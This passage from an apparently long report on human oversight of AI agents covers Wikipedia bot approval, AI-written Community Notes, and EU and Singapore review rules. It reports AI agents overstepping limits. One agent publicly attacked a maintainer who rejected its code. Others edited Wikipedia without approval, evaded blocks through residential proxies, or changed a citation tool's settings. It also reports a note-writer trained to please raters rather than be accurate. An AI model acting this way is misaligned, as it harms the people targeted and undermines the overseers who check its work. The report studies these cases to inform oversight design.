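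Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply to the attack. He reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. It later withdrew the article. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared for the attack, since he knew how such agents worked and had already removed much of his personal information from the internet. The agent's operator remained anonymous.

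Some recipients have begun to set their own rules. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now bars AI agents from opening requests or commenting on the project directly. People may use AI for help if they fully understand what they submit and check that the approach is correct. The maintainers say they reject low-value AI contributions to preserve limited developer time. NumPy's *AI Policy* also requires contributors to be able to explain their code, and SunPy asks in *AI Usage* that AI use not shift disproportionate effort onto the project. The *Generative AI Contributions Policy* of The Carpentries, a charity that teaches research computing and received one of the AI Village thank-you notes, bans contributions by agents.

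These rules shift some of the work of checking to the sender. A person who has to understand a change before submitting it can't send fifty in an afternoon, and has usually found the worst mistakes before a maintainer sees them. But an agent's operator can easily ignore them, and a volunteer then has to spot the violation and close the request, as Shambaugh did. A blanket ban also turns away agents whose contributions would be worth reviewing, unless the community can approve individual bots.

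## Earned permission to publish: Wikipedia bots and AI-written Community Notes

English Wikipedia approves bots one task at a time. Volunteers write and edit the encyclopedia, and since 2002 bots have helped them with chores such as correcting common misspellings. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot must be harmless and useful, have approval and run from its own account. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers, handles requests in public:

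1. The operator describes the task, including which pages the bot will edit and what it will change.
2. Members of the group and other editors ask questions. The operator has to show that editors want the task done.
3. The group can allow a trial, limited to a number of edits or days, and anyone can inspect the results.
4. If the trial goes well, the group approves the bot for that task. A new task usually needs a new request.
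5. An administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or strays from its task, and the group can withdraw its approval.

A bot that has corrected spelling for ten years has therefore earned no right to delete anything.

Wikipedia has looser rules for *assisted editing*, in which a person confirms each edit. Huggle, for example, shows a volunteer a queue of recent edits, and the volunteer decides which ones to undo. The volunteer is responsible for the result, but under the policy, confirming an edit doesn't prove that the volunteer paid attention to it. If someone's rapid edits contain errors that an attentive person would have avoided, the edits have to stop, whether a person or a program made them.

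### How ClueBot NG decides what to undo

ClueBot NG reverts vandalism, such as insults and deleted paragraphs, without a person approving each revert first. It scores each new edit between 0 and 1, using a neural network trained on edits that people have labelled as vandalism or not. If the score is above a threshold, the bot restores the previous version.

The operators choose the highest false alarm rate they will accept, and the software sets the threshold by trying out values on labelled edits that it did not use for training. If those include 10,000 good edits and the limit is 0.1%, the software can lower the threshold until ten good edits score above it.

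Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* page gives the catch rate at the current setting and an earlier one. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 10,000 edits, assuming 500 are vandalism.

| Highest false alarm rate | Vandalism caught | Vandalism reverted | Good edits reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (earlier setting) | about 55% | 275 | 24 |
| 0.1% (current setting) | about 40% | 200 | 10 |

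In this example, the stricter setting spares 14 good edits but lets through 75 more acts of vandalism, or about five for each good edit spared. The bot distinguishes vandalism from good edits about equally well at both settings (*d′* is between 2.8 and 2.9). The operators have only raised the amount of evidence required before it reverts an edit. Even at the stricter setting, about one revert in twenty would be a mistake.

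A catch rate of 40% is acceptable because Wikipedia's volunteers also check recent changes and watch articles they care about, so they can find what the bot misses. The bot only has to reduce their work, so its operators can set it cautiously.

When ClueBot NG reverts an edit, it leaves the editor a message with a link for reporting a mistake. Anyone can restore the text from the page's history, including the editor who wrote it. The bot normally won't revert the same person on the same page twice in a day, so it doesn't repeatedly undo the edits of someone who disagrees. Volunteers also review edits for the dataset used to train the bot.

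Restoring the text doesn't undo all the harm, since it won't bring back a newcomer who gave up after the bot wrongly reverted their edit. During the bot's trial, recorded in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), one user reported finding good-faith edits that it had reverted. Another wrote that it was discouraging to feel like "prey to a machine" and then face an arduous appeal.

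### Agents that never applied

In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and creating articles on subjects such as AI safety and forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, it was an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw, the software that MJ Rathbun also used. Volunteers who check new articles recognised an AI system's style and flagged the account on 6 March. The agent then disclosed what it was, and an editor blocked it.

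Gizmodo reports that the agent's operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it chose the articles itself and made changes without human approval. On its blog, the agent accepted that the block was fair because it had not applied for approval, but complained that its edits had been "cited and accurate".

Even if that was true, the approval process would have been a poor fit. "Write articles about forecasting" is too broad a task for anyone to tell when the agent has strayed from it. A trial would also take a lot of volunteers' time, because they can judge most reverts in seconds but have to read the sources to judge an article. The Wikipedian found one of the agent's articles good enough to pass a casual review, though not an expert one.

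The editors also tried to stop the agent with a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features. The string worked once, but the operator apparently changed the agent's code before the second attempt. Blocking the account was more reliable because it didn't depend on the agent or its operator.

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic look as if it comes from ordinary homes. They blocked that account too. Some editors argued that existing rules on bot-like editing already covered AI agents. Others replied that those rules are based on speed and volume, and an agent can edit at a human pace.

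That month the editors also tightened their rules on text from language models. The previous guideline only barred people from using models to generate articles from scratch. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the new guideline also covers existing articles. People may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own.

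In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales ruled out direct editing by AI because it still invents things, but he thought agents could alert editors to obscure news they would otherwise miss. The agent would gather information, and a person would decide what to do with it.

An approval process can't control anyone who ignores it. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, announced that agents it believed OpenAI operated had made unapproved edits to its wikis. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that almost all the edits were tests and that general readers would not have seen them. But a few changed a citation tool's settings, possibly so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах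 запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). The agents also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May, and reverting edits can't fix that kind of harm.

### Letting AI systems propose and people decide

The social network X lets AI systems write corrections, but its users decide which ones are published. These corrections, called Community Notes, are short, sourced comments that appear under misleading posts. Volunteers write notes, and others rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. The AI writer's notes carry a label and need the same support from human raters as anyone else's.

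A simple majority isn't enough, because a large political faction could then publish whatever it liked. X looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core formula, which predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints. The software infers these positions from who agrees with whom, so nobody has to declare their politics. *i*ₙ is the note's support left after accounting for shared viewpoints and generous raters. To appear, a note needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 and an *f*ₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass further checks.

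Suppose two notes each get 100 ratings, 90 "helpful" (counted as 1) and 10 "not helpful" (counted as 0). Each rater sits at +1 or −1 on the viewpoint scale and rates notes 0.4 on average. On the first note, 45 of the 50 raters from each side choose "helpful". On the second, all 90 raters from one side choose "helpful" and all ten from the other choose "not helpful". The first note gets an *i*ₙ of about 0.46 and can appear. The second gets about 0.10, because the formula attributes most of its support to a shared viewpoint.

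The formula also holds back notes with few ratings by treating each note as if it started with about nine ratings that pull its score towards zero. In this example, a note that everyone on both sides liked would still need 18 ratings. This protects against a handful of friends approving each other's notes, but it also delays good ones. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met every other condition of the core formula. A third had good enough ratings on average and only needed more ratings like these. Many will never get them, since 44% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

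### How an AI writer earns its quota

An AI writer has to pass a test before raters see its notes, and its later results determine how many it may submit. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system for X's owner, SpaceXAI, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). The test covers the writer's 50 most recent notes but does not establish that they are true. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass a classifier that screens for abuse, and enough must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will find them helpful.

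Only five of the 65 accounts that started the test failed the model's check. Another 32 went on to submit notes for rating, and the rest dropped out or passed but submitted nothing.

The daily quota is the stronger control. It depends on a *hit rate*, which is the number of notes raters accept minus the number they reject, divided by all the notes counted. A writer with 20 notes accepted, 5 rejected and 75 undecided has a hit rate of 15% and may submit up to 200 notes a day. At 20% the limit is 500. If raters reject three of the last five notes on which they reached a verdict, the limit falls to five a day. These rules don't apply to people, but a typical human writer would get about five notes a day under them, based on the averages that Miller and colleagues report.

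### What the raters accept

From September 2025 to March 2026, AI systems wrote 31,464 Community Notes, or 7.4% of the total, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Raters accepted a larger share of these than of notes by people. Li and Bakker (2026) got a different result in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, where they ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts.

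| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| All notes that appeared (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Notes that appeared, out of those with a verdict (R Street Institute) | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Notes on the same posts that appeared (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes on the same posts that raters rejected (Li and Bakker) | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The R Street Institute's comparison probably favors the AI systems, because they see posts that users have already flagged, while people write about whatever they like. Li and Bakker's display rates favor human notes, most of which came first. The typical human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for an AI note. When Li and Bakker used only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes got a slightly higher average score (0.21 compared with 0.18), but the difference in how many notes would have been displayed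 was not statistically significant. Raters therefore seem to like AI notes at least as much as human ones, but probably not twice as much.

Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes appearing each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June 2026 a single system, SpaceXAI's own Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared. Human writers still matter, since 30% of the posts with an accepted note had no AI proposal.

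Accepted notes can still be wrong. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that an AI writer posted mistaken notes about a video of the "No Kings" protests and later corrected itself to say that the footage was from 2025. Raters stopped another AI note that called Donald Trump a "private citizen". On divisive subjects, it may be more common for an accurate note never to appear. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes false claims about vote counting in the Los Angeles mayoral election that officials and fact-checkers had disputed. People and AI systems both wrote notes about the claims, but none got enough agreement among raters to appear. A study covered in eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) found that the system had missed the vast majority of false claims about the US midterms.

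Training on ratings increases the risk of confusing helpfulness with accuracy. SpaceXAI trained one of the Community Writer's models on what raters had previously found helpful. If raters reward a neutral tone and a respectable link, the model will learn to supply them, even in notes that are wrong. A test could measure this by showing raters false but well-phrased notes, provided that X kept those notes from appearing publicly.

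Concentration is also a concern. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote just over half of the notes that appeared in the first three weeks of May, and described them as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. DiResta later found that X itself ran the six dominant ones. X's Community Writer uses the same public interface as its competitors, and X publishes the ratings and the scoring code. But X now writes about half of the published notes and also sets the rules for accepting them, so any blind spot in its writer will affect thousands of notes.

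### Whether the raters can keep up

AI systems can write notes continuously, but they depend on volunteers to rate them. Most notes, whether written by people or AI systems, never receive a verdict. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, the effective minimum for a note to appear. The supply of raters may also be shrinking. Indicator cites research that found note requests, contributors and ratings all fell in the three months after X launched its chatbot Grok, though this doesn't prove Grok caused the decline.

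So far, AI writers have needed fewer ratings per successful note than human writers have, 304 compared with 908 by the R Street Institute's count. The Community Writer accounted for 52% of published notes with only 22% of the ratings, partly because it deletes its own notes when they seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after three ratings. This saves raters effort, but it may remove accurate notes on divisive subjects before raters on the other side have seen them.

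Laprevotte proposes an alternative rule that gets more out of existing ratings. A note would appear if its support was at least as strong, and its opposition at least as weak, as that of several notes X had already published. The note would also need enough support from both sides to still qualify after one more hostile rating. On past data, the rule published 75% of the notes that X had accepted, typically about an hour sooner, along with 35,945 others. A sample of raters judged the additional notes about as helpful as those that only X's rule had published. But the rule uses X's past decisions as its standard, so it could repeat X's past mistakes.

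### What each design needs

Wikipedia can let ClueBot NG act alone because its mistakes are easy to recognise and repair. Everyone can see a revert, and any editor can restore the old text without asking the operator. The task also comes up often enough to provide thousands of labelled examples, so the operators can measure the false alarm rate before they choose a setting. These safeguards would be much less useful if volunteers stopped checking recent changes, because the bot's mistakes and the vandalism it misses would stay in place.

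Community Notes depends on inaction doing little harm. When raters are overloaded, notes stay unpublished, whereas an overloaded press officer may click "release" without reading. Overloading raters therefore leads mainly to missing and late corrections rather than many bad ones. The average delay between a post and its note is already 26 hours, according to Laprevotte, and by then most people who will see the post have seen it.

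The design also needs many independent raters who are willing to disagree. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. Raters also need access to evidence, since without it they may agree only because they share a misconception.

The museum has no crowd of raters, and a notice about Sunday can't wait 26 hours. But it could require two people to agree on rare and sensitive messages. For example, before the agent sends a statement about a donor, it could need approval from both the press officer and the fundraising manager, neither of whom sees the other's answer. They know different things about the donor and worry about different mistakes, so the second approval adds more than a second press officer's would.

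Booking confirmations are closer to ClueBot NG's work, since the task is narrow and staff can check each message against the booking database. But nobody can revert an email, so the trial would have to come before the agent sends anything. The agent could draft 300 confirmations while the old system kept sending the real ones, and staff could compare the two. If the drafts were correct, the museum could let the agent send confirmations and nothing else. It would also need to decide in advance when to withdraw that permission. X cuts a writer's quota to five notes a day once raters have rejected three of the writer's last five, but the museum would probably want to go back to drafts after one confirmation with the wrong date.

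## Legal duties of human review: the EU's AI Act and data protection law

Wikipedia's editors and X set their own rules for when a person has to check a machine's work, but in the European Union some of these rules are set by law. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems, and Article 50(4) lets publishers leave a label off AI-written text if a person has reviewed it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions about people that a machine makes alone. None of these three provisions is based on how hard an action is to undo.

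### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess under EU product law, as with many medical devices. Or its intended purpose may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit, public benefits and law enforcement.

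The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Under the current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
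- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

The list does not include approving each action. A high-risk agent could act first and report afterwards, at level 7 of the 1978 scale, if this arrangement gave its overseers enough control for the risks involved.

The duty on automation bias is also modest, because the provider has to help overseers remain aware of the bias but doesn't have to show that they resist it. Awareness may help if it is specific, but a general warning that AI makes mistakes gives an overseer much less to act on. In the *Counting the Bandages* exercise, reviewers who knew that the drafter was wrong 30% of the time looked something up in every review.

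Article 14 of the AI Act requires an approval gate for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%. If the second person copies the first, they still catch only 60%.

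The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Agents outside Article 14

The museum's mail agent is not high-risk, because announcing closures isn't one of the listed purposes. A coding agent that can delete a company's live database and an agent that writes to strangers usually fall outside Article 14 too. But an agent that ranks job applicants is normally covered, even if only the personnel office sees its ranking.

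General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the draft guidelines, an agent counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A customer can also take on the provider's duties by giving an agent a new purpose, as the museum might if it used its mail agent to screen applications for jobs as guides. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

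A provider can't avoid high-risk status by adding a human approval step. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement doesn't affect the classification, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, and the human's role can help show that a system fits this description. But the draft guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), rule out exempting a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

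The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July and postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product law.

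### Review instead of a label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required organisations that use AI to write or alter text to disclose that they did so if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Breaking the rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

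The museum's closure notice probably needs no label, because closing a cold building for one Sunday is hardly a matter of public debate. A post on whether the museum should return a disputed statue would need either a label or human review. If the agent sent the same text privately to one journalist, it would need neither, because the text would not be published.

Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50, human review counts only if someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. A spelling check or a quick approval without real engagement isn't enough, so an editor who releases an unread draft gains no exemption.

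Automated review doesn't count either, however good it is. A publisher would have to start labelling its articles if it replaced its fact-checkers with a program, even one that outperformed them, as Anthropic's classifier outperformed its testers.

The exemption also lapses if an AI system substantively changes the text after the sign-off. Suppose the press officer approves the post about the statue, and the agent then shortens it for another site and translates it into French. The museum would have to label both new versions or have someone review them. The simplest safeguard is for the mail and publishing software to accept only the exact text the officer approved.

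Under the rule, publishers that review a text can leave off a label that might make readers trust it less. This gives them a reason to review the text, but also a reason to merely claim they did. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on what proof they must show.

### What counts as proof

A voluntary code of practice, published by the European Commission (2026) in June, sets out what publishers can show. Signatories without established review procedures have to write a policy that includes:

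- the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility
- an overview of the organisational measures and staff that they devote to review before publication.

They must also publish contact details for the responsible person, role or organisation. Media companies that already follow editorial standards under media law can rely on their existing procedures. Publishers that don't sign the code have to show compliance another way, and may get more requests for information.

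The code explicitly does not require signatories to record individual reviews, although they may. This leaves a gap, because the test in the guidelines is whether someone examined a particular text, while the evidence called for in the code is about the organisation. CNET could probably have produced most of that evidence when it published its error-filled finance articles, because it had named editors and a review procedure.

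The staffing overview still helps an inspector judge whether editors have time to review what they approve. If a publisher lists two editors working eight hours a day each and publishes 480 AI-written articles daily, each article gets at most two minutes on average, which isn't long enough to check the facts in most of them. For the statue post, the museum could go further than the code and keep the approved text, the officer's name and a note of the sources the officer consulted.

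### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

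Under guidelines that Europe's data protection regulators revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having someone click "approve". A decision is still solely automated if staff routinely apply the machine's result without any real influence on it. Human oversight has to be meaningful and not just a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

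Suppose a city's housing office uses an agent to read applications for housing benefit and draft refusals for a clerk to approve. A refusal can make someone lose their home, so it is clearly significant enough for Article 22. The result of the regulators' test then depends on how the office has organised the clerk's work.

| What matters | Probably a token gesture | Probably meaningful |
|---|---|---|
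| Authority | Only a supervisor can turn a refusal into an award | The clerk can award the benefit |
| Competence | The clerk knows the software but not the benefit rules | The clerk has been trained in the rules |
| Relevant data | The clerk sees only the draft letter | The clerk reads the application and supporting documents |
| Influence | The clerk approves drafts in bulk | The clerk decides each case and sometimes reaches a different result |

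The test doesn't set a minimum review time or rejection rate. But a clerk who has to clear 200 drafts in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read a file. Cigna's batch sign-offs would almost certainly fail this test, even though its doctors were competent to judge a claim.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The machine's output can also count as the decision when a different organisation has the final say. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. The agency explained in outline how it calculated scores but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

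In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The court had evidence that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because Article 22 wouldn't cover the score and the bank couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

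If the housing office bought fraud scores from a supplier and its clerks refused nearly everyone with a high score, the supplier could be making automated decisions under the ruling, even though a clerk signed every letter. The court didn't specify how heavily the clerks would have to rely on the scores for this to apply. The case also involved two separate organisations, so the "token gesture" test applies more directly when the agent and the clerk belong to the same office.

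If the clerk's approval fails that test, the office has to give each refusal a real review or find a legal basis for automatic refusals. The second option takes much less staff time. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 200 refusals a day takes 50 hours, or about seven clerks. If one in ten refused applicants contests the decision, reviewing only those cases takes five hours a day.

Reviewing every draft can leave fewer people wrongly refused than relying on appeals. Suppose 20 of the 200 refusals are wrong. If clerks review every draft and catch 60% of the errors, eight people don't get money they are owed. If the agent refuses people automatically and only one in ten of those wrongly refused contests the decision, 18 people don't get their money, even if every appeal succeeds. A right to human intervention mainly helps people who know about it and have the energy to use it.

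The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these were still under negotiation after the AI Act's amendments became law.

### Green's case against oversight rules

All these rules assume that a person can do the reviewing. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found little support for that assumption. The policies take three approaches:

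- *Restricting solely automated decisions*, as the GDPR does. Green objects that an agency can escape such a restriction by adding a superficial human role.
- *Emphasising discretion*, by stating that officials remain free to disagree with the algorithm. In experiments, people often follow bad advice and override good advice, so this freedom doesn't reliably improve decisions.
- *Requiring meaningful oversight*, for example by people who understand the system and have the authority to overrule it. Green found little evidence that training or explanations make people good at this.

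He argues that such policies can do harm as well as fail to help. An agency that might have had to abandon a flawed algorithm can keep it by promising that a person will check the results. The policy makes the algorithm look safe, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who was supposed to check.

In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a score that estimated whether a defendant would reoffend, although the company that produced it kept the formula secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and said that it must not determine the sentence. Defendants' protection therefore depended on judges giving the score the right weight without knowing how the company had calculated it.

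Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

The housing office could produce such evidence fairly cheaply by giving its clerks 200 old cases with known outcomes, including 40 in which the agent had wrongly drafted a refusal. If the clerks caught only 10 of those 40, the office couldn't honestly present the clerks as the main protection against wrong refusals. If they caught 35, the office would have a good answer to Green, whose evidence shows that oversight often fails, but not that it fails under every arrangement.

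### Authority and a responsible person

Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) distinguishes the claim that human oversight reduces bias and error from the claim that it creates accountability by assigning the task to particular people. Oversight could create accountability even where it doesn't reduce bias and error.

The AI Act supports this reply. Article 14 requires a way to override and stop the system, and Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Suppose the housing clerks miss most errors, but a charity reports that the agent is refusing everyone who has recently changed their name. An overseer with the authority to stop the agent can do so that afternoon, whereas without such an overseer the complaint might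 pass between departments for weeks while the refusals continue.

This is a good reason to have a stop button and someone in charge of it, but it doesn't justify counting each approval as a safeguard. The arrangement also depends on the person in charge having real control. If the office names a clerk who can't change the agent's settings or slow down the queue, it has created what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Article 50(4) reduces this danger for published text by allowing an organisation to hold editorial responsibility. The museum itself can take responsibility for the statue post, instead of leaving it to the press officer who clicked "release".

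### Singapore's approval checkpoints

Singapore's framework for AI agents is more relevant to the museum's choice. The country's media and technology regulator developed it, and the government published it in January 2026 as a best-practice guide rather than a law, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), advises organisations to define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval. These can include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

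The framework's examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. The framework therefore covers many of the agents that the EU's review rules leave out.

| What the agent does | AI Act, Article 14 | AI Act, Article 50(4) | GDPR, Article 22 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails a closure notice to 4,000 people | No | Probably not | No | Suggests approval |
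| Posts a statement about a disputed statue | No | Label or review | No | Suggests approval |
| Deletes a company's live database | Usually not | No | No | Suggests approval |
| Drafts refusals of housing benefit | Yes, from December 2027 | No | Yes, if the clerk's approval is a token gesture | Suggests approval |

The museum could reasonably require approval for public announcements and send its fifty daily booking confirmations without it. Read literally, "sending communications" would cover the confirmations too, but the framework gives these actions as examples and states that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale.

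It also covers tired reviewers in more detail than the EU rules do. It recommends that organisations audit their reviewers by tracking how often they reject or change the agent's actions and how long they take. A low rejection rate or very short response times may be signs of rubber-stamping. Response times are the more useful measure, because a good agent also produces a low rejection rate, whereas a reviewer who approves a housing file in two seconds can't have read it. Slow responses are weaker evidence of careful review, since a clerk may leave a draft open while doing something else.

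The framework's advice to use short, clear approval requests instead of long logs is harder to apply, because the experiment on approval screens suggests that reviewers also need to see the evidence. A short request can work if it includes the one fact the reviewer needs, such as the live calendar entry beside the date in the museum's notice.

The Chinese technology company Tencent describes in the framework how its coding agent explains complex commands in plain language. In one example, the agent tells the user that a database backup won't change the original data. This helps people who can't read the command, but they have to trust the explanation. If the same model writes both, it may be wrong about what the command does and give an incorrect explanation that sounds as confident as a correct one.

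For high-risk actions, the framework suggests asking reviewers to write a justification before they approve or reject. A clerk who has to cite evidence, as in "income above the limit, see payslip of 3 May", must at least find the payslip, whereas a stock phrase like "criteria not met" can be pasted into every case without opening the file.

The framework also recommends refusing actions by default when the approval system fails, for example because no supervisor can be reached. The museum would then need a second person who can release a closure notice when the press officer is off sick.

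## Calculating when to ask: LookOut and an outgoing-mail agent

Singapore's framework suggests where to put approval checkpoints, but not how to calculate whether a particular question is worth the interruption. LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that helped people make appointments, made that calculation each time its user opened a message. Eric Horvitz described the system in 1999 in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*.

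When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule something. Horvitz had trained the underlying classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct. If it couldn't identify the day, it opened the calendar at a suitable week instead of guessing. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a while and did nothing.

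### Two thresholds

Horvitz gave each possible outcome a *utility*, a score from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The scores in this table are invented.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Let *q* be the probability that the user has the goal *G* of making an appointment, and let *A* stand for acting and ¬ for "not". The expected utilities are:

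- acting: *q*·*u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *q*)·*u*(*A*, ¬*G*)
- not acting: *q*·*u*(¬*A*, *G*) + (1 − *q*)·*u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*)

Acting is better when *q* times the benefit of a wanted action exceeds (1 − *q*) times the harm of an unwanted one. The benefit is *u*(*A*, *G*) − *u*(¬*A*, *G*), or 0.6 in the table, and the harm is *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) − *u*(*A*, ¬*G*), or 0.9. Setting the two sides equal gives the threshold:

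*q*\* = harm ÷ (harm + benefit) = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

The threshold depends on the circumstances. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on another task, so the threshold rises. Someone in a hurry loses more when LookOut fails to help, so the threshold falls. Users could enter their own utilities or set the thresholds directly.

Asking adds a third row to the table. Suppose it scores 0.9 if the user wants an appointment, because answering takes a moment, and 0.8 if the user doesn't. The same formula gives both thresholds. Compared with doing nothing, asking has a harm of 0.2 and a benefit of 0.5, so LookOut should ask once the probability that the user wants an appointment is above 29%. Compared with asking, acting has a harm of 0.7 and a benefit of 0.1, so LookOut should act without asking only above 87.5%.

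If questions annoyed the user so much that the scores for asking fell to 0.6 and 0.5, asking would not be the best choice at any probability, and LookOut would go back to a single threshold of 60%.

Current AI agents often ask when they don't need to. The models tested in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) asked for clarification on 82–93% of requests that were clear from context. In four model families, the model's internal state contained the right answer even when it asked. In LookOut's terms, the estimate was good but the threshold for acting was too high.

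*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains agents to choose between acting, gathering more evidence, asking the user and handing over to a person. The training replays the same situation with each choice and compares the resulting success, interaction burden and critical errors. Gathering evidence is a useful addition to Horvitz's three choices, because the museum's agent could check the calendar again without taking up anyone's time.

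### When the person asked may be wrong

LookOut asked users what they wanted, a question they could answer. The museum's press officer wants to announce the closure, so the officer may answer yes to "Send this notice?" even if the notice gives the wrong day. The value of asking therefore depends on how often the officer notices the mistake.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures by comparing the expected value of each. The comparison uses how often failures occur, how often each misses them or raises false alarms, and how much is gained by right decisions and lost by wrong ones.

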